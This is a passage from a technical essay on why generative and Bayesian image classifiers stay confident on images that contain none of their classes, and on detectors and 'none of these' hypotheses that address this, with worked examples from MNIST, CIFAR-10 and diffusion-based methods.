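These settings determine how quickly the confidence falls. If the other nine digits contribute almost nothing, a confidence of 90% means that exp(α l_y) for the best digit is 80 times η. The table shows how the confidence changes when all ten scaled scores α l_y then fall by the same amount.

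| Fall in every scaled score | Best exp(α l_y) divided by η | Confidence with the offset | Confidence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 80 | 90% | Near 100% |
| 2 nats | 10.8 | 57% | Near 100% |
| 5 nats | 0.54 | 15% | Near 100% |
| 10 nats | 0.004 | 10% | Near 100% |

With α at 440, the scaled score falls by 5 nats when l_y falls by only about 0.011, so the offset takes effect soon after the fit becomes worse than usual. The offset adds the same amount to every digit, so it does not change which digit has the highest probability, and ABS still classified 99.0% of clean test digits correctly. However, it does lower confidence on ordinary digits, half of which get less than 90%.

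Schott and colleagues tested ABS on fooling images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen digit to at least 90%. This produced unrecognisable images with high-confidence predictions for both an ordinary convolutional network and one trained to resist adversarial changes. They found no such predictions for ABS away from the training data.

This evidence is limited. The paper illustrates the result with pictures for the digit 1 and gives no success rates over many searches. It also acknowledges that the structure of ABS prevents attackers from calculating gradients directly, which might give it an unfair advantage. A search that fails for this reason does not prove that no fooling images exist.

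The same kind of offset did not help ordinary convolutional networks with unrecognisable images. Schott and colleagues chose η for such a network by the same rule, which gave 143,900 with α = 1. With that value, a logit of about 16.3 gives 90% confidence if the other digits contribute almost nothing. The offset probably failed because a discriminative network's logit does not measure how closely an image resembles a digit, so a search can find a meaningless pattern that raises the logit past this level. An ABS score has a ceiling because the squared difference cannot fall below zero, and an image can approach that ceiling only by matching something the decoder can generate from a typical code.

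The offset thus works only with a score that reflects absolute fit, which is harder to obtain for photographs than for digits. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, ABS was only 54% accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that pixel-by-pixel distance, which the ABS score depends on, is useful for MNIST but agrees poorly with human perception of natural images.

### Using the distance itself as confidence

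A classifier can also avoid the cancellation by not converting its scores into probabilities. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained one image generator for each digit. They used either VAEs or generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. For each test image, they searched every generator for the closest image it could produce. They then chose the digit with the closest match and used the closeness of that match as the confidence.

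This differs from a softmax over the same distances. For example, a clear 7 might be 0.001 from the closest image made by the 7 generator and 0.004 from the closest image made by the next best generator. For an unfamiliar symbol, the two smallest distances might be 0.010 and 0.013. The difference is 0.003 in both cases, so a softmax over the negatives of these two distances would give the same two probabilities for both images, even though the smallest distance is ten times as large for the unfamiliar symbol.

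Wang and colleagues combined MNIST test digits with 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in 50 alphabets. They resized the characters to match the digits and removed any that a person might read as digits. They let each classifier answer only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, and counted every answer to an Omniglot character as an error. As the threshold rises, a classifier with a useful confidence score should classify fewer images, and its error rate should approach zero.

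The error rate of an ordinary convolutional network did not fall below 6.1%. Even at the highest confidence the computer's number format could represent, the network labelled 5,644 images, including 343 Omniglot characters, and no higher threshold was available to exclude them. The error rate of the generative classifiers did fall to zero. The convolutional network labelled one character with the highest possible confidence, but the closest image from any GAN was at a distance of about 0.01, compared with about 0.001 for MNIST digits.

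The generative classifiers were less accurate on digits than the convolutional network when the threshold was low enough to let most digits through. The GAN version classified 97.8% correctly and the VAE version 98.4%. Wang and colleagues got the best results by combining the methods. They used absolute distance to decide whether any digit fit well enough to answer, and the convolutional network's trained class boundaries to choose the digit. The error rate was then no higher than that of the convolutional network alone at any threshold.

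The comparison changed both the model and the type of score, since the convolutional network's score was a normalised probability and the generative classifier's was a raw distance. It therefore does not show that generative modelling was essential. Wang and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour classifier can also use its distance to the closest training image as a confidence score. The reliability of the generative score also depends on the quality of the generators. In one error, the generator for 8 produced a close match to a 5, so a small distance does not guarantee that the image contains the generator's digit.

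### Diffusion and autoregressive models as classifiers

Diffusion models generate images by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. During training, the network receives noisy images, each with a class label or text description, and learns to predict the added noise. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) uses such models as classifiers without further training.

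One method adds a random amount of noise to the test image and runs a diffusion model once for each candidate class, with a prompt such as the name of a dog breed. In each run, the model predicts the added noise, and the method records the squared error. It repeats this with different noise, averages the errors for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest average. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) describes a similar procedure that scores each class by how accurately the model restores the clean image.

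The averaged error takes the place of a likelihood because the negative error, up to a constant, approximates a lower bound on log p(x|y). If E_y is the average error for class y and all classes are equally common, the class posterior is approximately

p(y|x) = exp(−E_y) / Σ_k exp(−E_k)

This is again a softmax, so adding 2,000 to every error leaves the class probabilities unchanged, just as lowering every log-likelihood equally did for the digits. Choosing the class with the smallest error, without calculating probabilities, also fails to detect an image that fits every class poorly, because some error is always the smallest.

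Li and colleagues deliberately use the cancellation. The error for a given prompt varies so much with the random noise that even thousands of trials do not measure it precisely enough to separate the classes. The difference in error between two prompts is much more stable when both are tested with the same noise. For a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, for example, the individual errors varied widely from one noise sample to the next, but the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much more consistent. The method therefore uses the same noise samples for every class, which removes the shared variation and makes classification practical.

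The classifier discards unlikely classes early to save time. On a collection of pet photographs, it tests each breed 25 times per image, keeps the five with the smallest average errors, and tests those another 225 times each. It would put an image without a pet through the same stages and still assign it a breed.

*A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024) supports the use of these errors in Bayes' rule. It shows that a term diffusion classifiers omit from the likelihood bound is the same for every image and class, so leaving it out does no harm. The softmax discards information about overall fit because it removes the part of the error that all prompts share for a given image, which can be much larger for one image than for another.

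According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), the method's main assumption is that the network should predict the noise more accurately when it receives the correct label. If an image contains none of the candidate classes, no label is correct, so the assumption gives no basis for predicting which label will have the smallest error or by how much.

When an image contains none of the known classes, its background may determine the label. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier based on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a discriminative vision-language model that uses the same text encoder. The diffusion classifier lost far more accuracy than OpenCLIP when the background of a photograph changed but the object stayed the same. This is plausible because its score adds up errors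 over the whole image, most of which may be background. An empty pasture could then get the label "cow" because the grass fits that prompt better than the others. However, the study kept the object in every picture, so it did not test this case.

Autoregressive models use the same softmax but compute its inputs differently. They represent an image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list of visual codes and predict each token from the class and the earlier tokens. The class-conditional log-likelihood is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. With 256 tokens, an average advantage of 0.1 nats per token gives one class a lead of about 26 nats.

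Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, improved autoregressive generative classifiers by averaging the log-likelihood over several random token orders. Their largest model classified 81.3% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion classifier of similar size and 82.7% for a discriminative classifier built on DINOv2. Generative classifiers are now competitive on ordinary photographs. Averaging over token orders makes the comparison between classes more accurate, but it does not test whether any class fits the image.

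Fetaya and colleagues had found that likelihood training makes too little use of the class. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) tried to correct this by fine-tuning an autoregressive model to raise an image's likelihood under the correct label and lower it under a wrong one. This improves the gaps between classes on images that have a correct label, but the training contains no images without one. They also found that a slight disturbance that left an image looking almost identical changed 69% of its tokens and noticeably altered its estimated likelihood. To reduce this instability, they summed the likelihood over several disturbed copies.

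### Missing measurements for current models

There appear to be no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of the class probabilities that diffusion or autoregressive classifiers give to images that contain none of the candidate classes. Because of the formula, the posterior cannot show that all the classes fit equally poorly, but the formula does not determine how confident the classifiers are in practice. The probabilities could be nearly equal on pure noise if the prompts make little difference to the prediction errors. If one prompt happens to suit the texture or background, its class could get a probability close to 100%.

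Most existing tests of these classifiers on "out-of-distribution" images use images that still contain a known class. Sudakov and colleagues used artistic renditions, sketches, unusually difficult photographs, and pictures with noise or compression damage. Each of these images has a correct answer, so the tests measure accuracy.

Other recent work does use images from outside the known classes, but scores their overall fit instead of calculating a class posterior. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a diffusion model's error and its likelihood as detection scores, with and without class labels. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) evaluates each image with an empty class label, so the score does not depend on choosing a class. *DUO* (2026) compares diffusion-based detectors across 12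 pairs of image collections. These detectors keep the absolute score that a diffusion classifier's softmax removes, but their results do not show how confident the classifier would be.

An experiment in *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) comes closer because it includes both a class label and an absolute score. It treats trucks as the unknown class in CIFAR-10. A separate classifier predicts a label for each image, and a diffusion model estimates the image's likelihood with that label. The classifier was rarely overconfident in a wrong class. When it was, including for one truck, the estimated likelihood was much lower than for images the classifier labelled correctly and confidently. But the class probabilities came from the separate classifier, so the experiment does not show what Bayes' rule would have given using the diffusion model's likelihoods for each known class.

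## Why the image likelihood can miss the absence of an object

Bayes' rule divides out the image likelihood p(x), but a generative classifier still computes it. The classifier could therefore use p(x) to decide whether to answer and the class posterior to decide which class to name. In the example with the digits 7, 1 and 3, a threshold of −500 on log p(x) would accept the image at −101 and reject the one at −901, although both had the same posterior.

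This works if images with no candidate class reliably have lower likelihoods than ordinary images. In principle they should, because, as Mackowiak and colleagues point out, a model of the true distribution would assign zero density to any image the training source could not produce.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya et al.) applied this idea using the negative log-likelihood in bits per value, where a lower number means a likelier image. Their digit classifier rejected everything above 1.4 bits and still accepted every real test digit. Their CIFAR-10 classifier rejected everything above 4 bits and accepted 78.6% of real test photographs. These thresholds easily rejected random noise, but a likelihood threshold can fail on smoother images.

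### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported the best-known failure in 2019, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Models trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for numbers, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. Rejecting images whose p(x) falls below a threshold would therefore reject frogs and ships before house numbers.

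Treating the likelihood as a measure of compression helps explain the failure. The higher the likelihood a model gives an image, the fewer bits a compression program based on that model needs to store it. At 3.5 bits per value, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,750 bits. Only a few of them depend on the class, and nearly all the rest describe edges, colour gradients and texture. At 2 bits per value, a smoother image of the same size would take about 4,600 fewer bits, whatever it shows. Many house-number photographs are smooth, with a few strokes on a plain surface.

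Training reinforces the effect. Li and colleagues write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that normalizing flows trained on raw images tend to learn correlations between nearby pixels instead of what the images depict. Simplicity may not be the whole cause, since *DUO* also lists an explanation based on the geometry of high-dimensional densities. But simplicity does explain why p(x) can be a poor guide to whether an object is present. A camera-trap picture of an empty forest has almost the same leaves, bark and shadows as a picture with a deer in it, and these details determine most of the likelihood.

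Li and colleagues go further and argue that p(x) would be the wrong quantity even if the model were perfect. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image comes from somewhere other than the training source are proportional to

p(x | elsewhere) / p(x | training source)

A generative model of ordinary images gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the likelihood of the image if it is ordinary. The numerator is its likelihood if it is something else, and that depends on what else might turn up. Some methods therefore compare the ordinary model's likelihood with that of a background model.

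They illustrate the gap with a single measurement. Ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary values ranks every value by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. It gives −2 and 2 the same rank, although unfamiliar values hardly ever fall near −2. A model centred far below 0 describes the ordinary values very poorly, but it ranks larger values as more unusual, which raises the AUROC to 92%, the highest possible for these two curves.

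The same conflict appeared with images. Li and colleagues trained normalizing flows of several sizes on photographs of faces and used the likelihood to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models with the worst likelihoods were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, detection worsened as likelihoods improved. They also fitted one bell curve per class to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier. They then gradually made the fit worse by replacing the measured spread of the features with a generic one, and detection of unlisted objects steadily improved.

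The likelihood also depends on how many varieties of each object the training source contains. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, and so are the breeds within each species, each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the images and each cat breed 5%. A model that captures these frequencies makes a typical dog look 100 times as unusual as a typical cat. This ratio accurately describes the collection but is useless for finding pictures that contain neither animal.

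### Blends of two photographs

House numbers are at least real photographs of real things. Fetaya and colleagues tested images that no camera would produce, by mixing two real images from different classes pixel by pixel:

x_α = α x₁ + (1 − α) x₀

At α = 0 and α = 1 this gives the original images, and at α = 0.5 an equal blend. They used only pairs in which the classifier labelled both originals correctly and both passed the likelihood threshold. For each pair they tested 100 values of α between 0 and 1.

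On MNIST, the threshold worked as intended. Across 1,487 pairs, the average likelihood fell as the blend moved away from either original, and the probabilities of both original classes dropped quickly. Every blend passed as a real digit in only 0.5% of the pairs.

CIFAR-10 gave the opposite result. Across 1,179 pairs, the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the real photographs, and every blend passed the threshold. The same threshold rejected more than a fifth of CIFAR-10's real test photographs. The class probabilities moved smoothly from one class to the other, and no image in between had a likelihood low enough to mark it as strange.

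Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the class of an image determines its pixels. If an image shows a 3, a model can predict most of the pixels, and a half-strength 7 drawn across the 3 doesn't fit those predictions. If a photograph shows a cat, the pose, position, fur and background can still vary, so the model has to allow for many different pixel values. To check this explanation, they repeated the experiment with the MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds described earlier. The digits were as easy to classify as before, but the likelihoods of the blends now behaved as they had on CIFAR-10.

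Blending also smooths an image, which probably contributes. An equal blend of two unrelated photographs with the same contrast has about 71% of that contrast, because light areas in one often coincide with dark areas in the other. A model that gives high likelihood to smooth images would favour the blend.

The open path between classes also let attackers fool the classifier. One attack starts from a real image of the desired wrong class and moves step by step towards the image under attack, keeping the wrong label. Fetaya and colleagues also required every step to pass the likelihood threshold. The attack got within the permitted distance of the image under attack for all the CIFAR-10 images and none of the MNIST images.

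Blends do not always get a high likelihood. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with their score-based classifier, which models CIFAR-10 better than the earlier classifier did (3.11 bits per value, compared with 3.53). They averaged the log-likelihood over 500 pairs at 24 mixing proportions and found that it was lower for blends than for the original photographs.

It is unclear how useful the dip would be in practice, because Zimmermann and colleagues reported averages and did not set a rejection threshold. Real photographs vary widely in likelihood, so blends can be less likely on average and still mostly fall within the normal range. Despite the dip, small adversarial changes fooled the classifier every time. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that high likelihoods between classes cannot explain this weakness.

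### A nearly perfect model with confident errors

A better model may remove the problem with blends, but even an almost perfect one does not guarantee safety. Fetaya and colleagues proved this with an artificial example built from balls and shells (annuli).

The data are points in a space of d dimensions, and the two classes are equally common. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ, with a small fraction λ₁ inside the ball of radius 1. Nearly all of class 1 lies between radius 2 and radius 3, with an even smaller fraction λ₂ inside the ball of radius 1. The model describes class 1 perfectly, and its only error is to spread class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

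In high dimensions this mistake is tiny, because almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface. With d = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, the inner ball has only about 4 × 10^−42 of the volume within radius 1.1, so spreading class 0 evenly puts practically all of it in the shell, where nearly all of it belongs. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.000001, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much lower the model's average log-likelihood is than the true distribution's, is less than 0.01 nats.

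Inside the inner ball, however, the mistake decides the answer:

true p(class 0 | x) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) ≈ 99%

model's p(class 0 | x) = 1 / (1 + λ₂(1 + Δ)^d) ≈ 4 × 10^−36

An attacker can take a point of class 0 from the shell and move it inwards by at most 0.1. The point still belongs to class 0 with 99% probability, but the model gives class 1 a probability of almost 1. The move also multiplies the model's density at the point by about 10^35, so no minimum threshold on p(x) can detect it. Almost half of all points lie in the shell and are therefore vulnerable to this attack.

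The proof holds however small the permitted divergence between model and distribution, in either direction. If the dimension is high enough, there is a distribution and a model that close to it with the same flaw. A small average error therefore cannot guarantee that confident mistakes have low likelihood.

The example does not show that photographs are arranged like these shells. Fetaya and colleagues say that the flaw comes from the geometry of the data, not from any particular way of training. Every attacked point also has a correct class, so the proof bears only indirectly on images without one. Training keeps a model accurate where ordinary images are common, but the average error can stay tiny even when the model is wrong by an enormous factor where such images are rare.

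### Testing for typicality

A detector can also reject strange images whose likelihoods are too high. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a typicality test that rejects an image if its log-likelihood is too far above or below the average for the training images.

In high dimensions, a model may almost never produce samples near the point where its density is highest. Suppose a model draws 3,072 independent numbers, as many as there are values in a CIFAR-10 image, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The list with the highest density is all zeros. But the squares of the numbers almost always add up to about 3,072, so the model practically never produces a list close to all zeros. The log density of the all-zero list is 1,536 nats above that of a typical draw, while typical draws differ by only about 39 nats. A lower threshold on density therefore accepts the all-zero list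 as the best possible example, while a typicality test rejects it because its density is too far from that of typical draws.

The halfway blend of two such draws is another example. Its squared values add up to about 1,536, so its log density is about 768 nats higher than that of either original, and the typicality test would easily reject it. In the experiment by Fetaya and colleagues, however, blends of CIFAR-10 photographs had only slightly higher likelihoods than the originals, so an upper threshold might have missed most of them.

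Mackowiak and colleagues applied a version of the test to generative classifiers trained on ImageNet. The log-likelihoods of their training images were spread very unevenly around the average, so they chose the two thresholds to cut off equal shares of training images at the top and bottom. This made little difference to the results. They trained several models with a setting, β, that controls how much weight training gives to classification relative to modelling the images. The unfamiliar images were ImageNet photographs altered in 15 ways, such as by adding noise, blur or artificial snow.

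| β | Accuracy on ordinary images | AUROC, average of 15 alterations | AUROC, Gaussian noise | AUROC, out-of-focus blur | AUROC, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (images only) | None | 77.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% | 38.1% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 73.6% | 94.8% | 87.8% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 74.6% | 65.9% | 89.3% | 56.9% | 37.6% |
| 32 | 76.2% | 55.8% | 81.6% | 39.8% | 43.9% |
| Infinite (classes only) | 76.3% | 44.2% | 39.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |

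Detection improved as training gave more weight to modelling the images, but accuracy fell somewhat. With β at 2, the test detected noise and most kinds of blur well. For snow the AUROC was only 30.9%, which means that the test usually rated snowy photographs as more typical than untouched ones. The AUROC was also below 50% for frost and changes in brightness.

All these altered photographs still show their object, so a detector of missing objects should not react to either noise or snow. The test's response instead depended on the kind of alteration, which suggests that it mainly measures the texture of the image. Its results on other collections also suggest this. In a comparison in *DUO*, a typicality test for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 71.4% on house numbers, clearly better than a reversed ranking, but only 55.8% on photographs of the unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-100.

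Li and colleagues object that "typical" has no single meaning. In the example with 3,072 numbers, the all-zero list has an atypical sum of squares but a typical average, because the average of a real draw is close to zero. A list of all ones has the expected sum of squares, but its average is 55 standard deviations too high. Someone has to choose which property to check, and the right choice depends on the unfamiliar images they hope to catch.

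### Diffusion models and reconstruction error

Most of these experiments used normalizing flows, which diffusion models have overtaken as image generators. Li and colleagues tested whether diffusion models had the same weakness. They used a Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet, and scored each image by the model's average error in removing added noise. As in diffusion classifiers, this error is used in place of the likelihood, and a high error should indicate an unfamiliar image.

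The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. It failed on Describable Textures, a collection of surfaces and patterns such as stripes, and Li and colleagues call this failure catastrophic. When they added noise to the texture photographs, the model often restored them accurately, although it had not been trained on that collection. A model can evidently restore stripes without having learned about striped surfaces as such. This failure matters for images with no candidate class, because many texture photographs show a pattern and no distinct object.

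*DUO* explains how such reversals can happen. Noise destroys information, so many clean images could have produced the same noisy image. The denoiser with the lowest average squared error outputs the average of these clean images, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities depend on the collection the images come from, so the ideal denoiser for ordinary images differs from the one for unfamiliar images.

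A detector has only the ordinary one. On unfamiliar images it makes errors for two separate reasons: the noise has destroyed information that no denoiser could recover, and the denoiser expects images of a different kind. The two contributions simply add up, which gives

error on unfamiliar images − error on ordinary images = (V_q − V_p) + M

Here V_p is the average error of the ideal denoiser for ordinary images when applied to such images, and V_q is the same quantity for unfamiliar images. Their difference measures how much harder one collection is to denoise than the other. The mismatch M is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy unfamiliar images.

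M, the part that detects unfamiliarity, is never negative. But V_q − V_p is negative whenever the unfamiliar images are easier to denoise. If it is negative enough to outweigh M, the unfamiliar images have the lower error, and the detector ranks them as more ordinary than the familiar images.

The reversal can occur with a single measurement. In this example, ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar values have the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the ideal ordinary denoiser halves every noisy value. V_p is 0.5, V_q is 0.2 and M is about 0.11, so the average error is 0.5 on ordinary values and about 0.31 on unfamiliar ones. The error is lower on unfamiliar values because they tend to be closer to 0, and the denoiser pulls its estimates towards 0.

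The same thing happened with house numbers, the images that had exposed the problem with likelihoods in 2019. Javid and colleagues, who developed DUO, used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ordinary images and estimated each term with trained denoisers. House numbers were much easier to denoise than the photographs, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, depending on the dataset and noise level. Reconstruction error alone gave an AUROC of 14.8% for detecting house numbers against CIFAR-10, which means that the model reconstructed the house number better than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 85% of comparisons.

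Reversing the score would not solve the problem. When house numbers were the ordinary images and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar ones, reconstruction error was usually higher for the unfamiliar images, as intended, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The correct direction depends on which collection is easier to denoise, and that cannot be determined for images the detector has not seen.

### What DUO adds to the reconstruction error

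DUO combines the reconstruction error with a sensitivity score, which measures how much the denoiser's internal activity changes when its input changes slightly. It adds noise to an image and records the activity of one intermediate layer. It then shifts the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along 32 random directions and records how the activity changes. The sensitivity score is the combined strength of the three largest independent patterns of change. A high score counts as evidence that the image is unfamiliar.

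A simplified model shows why this can work when reconstruction fails. In the model, ordinary images lie on two parallel sheets, and unfamiliar ones lie on a third sheet halfway between them. Heavy noise makes images from the two ordinary sheets nearly indistinguishable, so the denoiser outputs a point near the middle. That point is almost exactly right for the unfamiliar images, so they have lower reconstruction error than the ordinary ones.

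But moving an image slightly towards one sheet changes the sheets' probabilities most when the image is in the middle, and changes them little when it is already close to a sheet. Sensitivity is therefore higher on average for the unfamiliar images. Javid and colleagues proved this for the simplified model, and experiments support it for trained networks. The experiments also showed that middle layers usually carry a clearer signal than the final output.

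Setting up DUO requires no unfamiliar images. It rotates and flips ordinary images and chooses the layer whose sensitivity changes most reliably. It also uses these transformed images to weight each score. The next table compares its average AUROC with that of the best other detector on each group of tests.

| Ordinary images | Unfamiliar images | Best other detector | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and faces, each in turn | The other three collections | 83.8% | 89.7% |
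| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Each other and small ImageNet photographs | 79.4% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Scenes and textures | 84.8% | 89.3% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | House numbers and textures | 73.2% | 88.2% |
| Faces, 256 by 256 pixels | Animal faces and microscope images | 82.6% | 99.9% |

In the first group of tests, reconstruction error alone had an average AUROC of 70.4% and sensitivity alone 85.6%, so most of the gain over reconstruction comes from sensitivity. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, combining the two raised the AUROC from 14.8% to 98.6%. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with 9.48 seconds for the strongest other detector in that group.

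Some of the individual results behind these averages are weak. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary collection, DUO reached only 65.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 54.4% on faces, the latter close to guessing. The result for faces is hard to interpret, because CIFAR-100 has classes for men, women and children. With ImageNet as the ordinary collection, DUO reached 81.3% on textures, the kind of image on which the Diffusion Transformer had failed. Another diffusion-based detector reached 86.0%.

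All these tests also compare collections from different sources, which usually differ in framing, sharpness and colour as well as content. None compares a scene containing a known object with the same scene after the object has gone. A high AUROC for separating faces from microscope images is therefore weak evidence of how DUO would handle an empty picture from a camera trap.

Javid and colleagues raised the average for the first group from 89.7% to 92.0% by using example images from one unfamiliar collection to choose the layer and noise levels. The largest improvement was for CIFAR-100 and faces, from 54.4% to 76.9%, but in that case the examples were also faces.

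## Giving "none of these" a place in Bayes' rule

The detectors described so far run alongside a classifier and leave its class probabilities unchanged. Another approach is to change those probabilities. Applying Bayes' rule to a closed list of classes assumes that the image belongs to one of them, which is false for a patch of noise. The first Bayesian remedy is to add a hypothesis, "none of these", with its own prior probability and density.

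Let π be the prior probability that an image has no candidate class. Let b(x) be the *background density*, the density of image x among such images. If p(k) is the share of class k among the images that do have a candidate class, Bayes' rule gives

P(none|x) = π b(x) / [π b(x) + (1 − π) Σ_k p(k) p(x|k)]

P(class y|x) = [1 − P(none|x)] × p(y|x)

The p(y|x) in the second line is the class posterior over the closed list. Adding "none of these" multiplies every class probability by the same factor, so it never changes which known class is most probable. The sum in the first line is the image likelihood. The closed-list calculation divided it out, but here the probability of "none of these" depends on how large it is relative to the background density.

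### The two bell curves with a background

In the earlier example, classes A and B followed bell curves centred on −1 and 1, and the classifier was almost certain that x = 10 belonged to B. Now suppose that 1% of inputs belong to neither class and are spread evenly between −20 and 20. The background density in that range is then 1/40, or 0.025, and A and B each have a prior of 0.495.

At x = 1, the weight of "none" is 0.01 × 0.025 = 0.00025, and the weights of A and B are 0.0267 and 0.1975. At x = 10, the weight of "none" is still 0.00025, but the weight of B has fallen to about 5 × 10^−19.

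| x | A | B | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.9% |
| 4.65 | Practically 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | Practically 100% |

The classifier now gives different answers at 0, where both classes fit equally well, and at 10, where neither fits.

The prior has a limited effect in this example because the bell curves fall steeply. "None" overtakes B at about 3.9 if its prior is 10%, and at about 5.8 if its prior is 0.01%. Spreading the background over a range 100 times as wide has nearly the same effect as dividing the prior by 100, since the background enters the formula only through the product π b(x).

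The shape of the background matters more. At x = 25, outside the assumed range, the background density is zero, so "none" has zero probability and the classifier again picks B with full confidence. For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a background that gives some density to every possible image.

### The offset as a hidden "none"

The offset η that the digit classifier ABS adds to every digit's exponentiated score is a "none" hypothesis in disguise.

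Write L_y for exp(α l_y), S for the sum of the L_y over all digits, and K for the number of digits. The formula that Schott and colleagues use is

p(y|x) = (L_y + η) / (S + Kη)

Now define w = S / (S + Kη), so that 1 − w = Kη / (S + Kη). Splitting the fraction into its two parts gives

p(y|x) = L_y / (S + Kη) + η / (S + Kη) = w × L_y/S + (1 − w) / K

The term L_y/S is the ordinary softmax, which is the posterior given that the image shows some digit. The weight w has the form of the probability that the image shows a digit. The remaining probability, 1 − w, belongs to "none", but the formula divides it equally among the ten digits.

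If we treat the L_y as likelihoods and the digits as equally common, the first formula of this section gives the same w when η = b π/(1 − π), where the background density b is the same for every image. The offset η therefore determines only the product of b and the prior odds π/(1 − π). The value Schott and colleagues chose, 0.000039, could correspond to a background density of 0.000039 and a prior of 50%, or to a density about 100 times as high and a prior of 1%.

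On a digit with the median confidence of 90%, the implied probability of "none" is 11%. It rises to 48% when all the scaled scores fall by 2 nats, and to 95% when they fall by 5. An 11% chance that a typical clean digit is not a digit seems high. Schott and colleagues set η to give a particular confidence on digits, not to match how often other images occur.

ABS reports only the final probabilities, and w cannot be recovered from them. Suppose the output is 55% for the digit 8 and 5% for each of the others. There may be a 50% chance that the image shows no digit, and if it does show one, it is certainly an 8. Or the image may certainly show a digit, with a 55% chance that it is an 8. A user deciding whether to look for a better photograph or check the camera needs to know which is true. Reporting 1 − w as an eleventh probability would distinguish the two cases.

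The same loss occurs in discriminative networks that learn to give every class equal probability on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the ideal result of such training is

p(y|x) = p(in|x) p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) / K

where "in" means that the image comes from the ordinary source and not from the outliers. This is the same formula, with p(in|x) as w. Using its confidence to detect strange images can put them in the wrong order. A digit that is equally likely to be a 3 or a 7 gets 50%. An image with a 40% chance of showing no digit gets 64% if the classifier would otherwise be certain of its label, so a confidence threshold would reject the ambiguous digit first.

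In principle, then, p(in|x) is the better score, but only if the training outliers resemble the images that turn up later. In practice the choice matters little. Across five combinations of training data, the average share of unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% threshold was 19.3% with the reject class's probability and 19.6% with the largest probability among the ordinary classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the largest ordinary-class probability for unknown situations. It equals p(in|x) times the largest conditional class probability, so it depends less on the choice of outliers.

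### Two mixtures of bell curves

The background in ABS is constant, and networks trained on outliers represent it only implicitly. Meinke and Hein model it explicitly. Their class probabilities are

p(y|x) = [p(y|x, in) p(x|in) + (λ/K) p(x|out)] / [p(x|in) + λ p(x|out)]

The factor p(y|x, in) comes from an ordinary softmax network. The densities p(x|in) and p(x|out) are Gaussian mixtures, each a sum of 100 bell curves in the space of images. p(x|in) describes the ordinary training images, and p(x|out) describes a large collection of varied small photographs. The constant λ is the prior odds of "out" against "in", which Meinke and Hein set to 1. They trained the network and the mixtures together by maximum likelihood.

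The guarantee of low confidence far from the data depends on the widths of the curves. During training, Meinke and Hein force every background curve to be at least twice as wide as the widest ordinary curve, so the background density shrinks more slowly with distance. Their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class probability exceeds 1/K by more than a chosen margin.

In a one-dimensional example, each mixture is a single Gaussian centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary inputs and 2 for the background, and the softmax network is 100% certain of one of ten classes everywhere. The final confidence is then 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2, 16% at 3 and 10.02% at 5.

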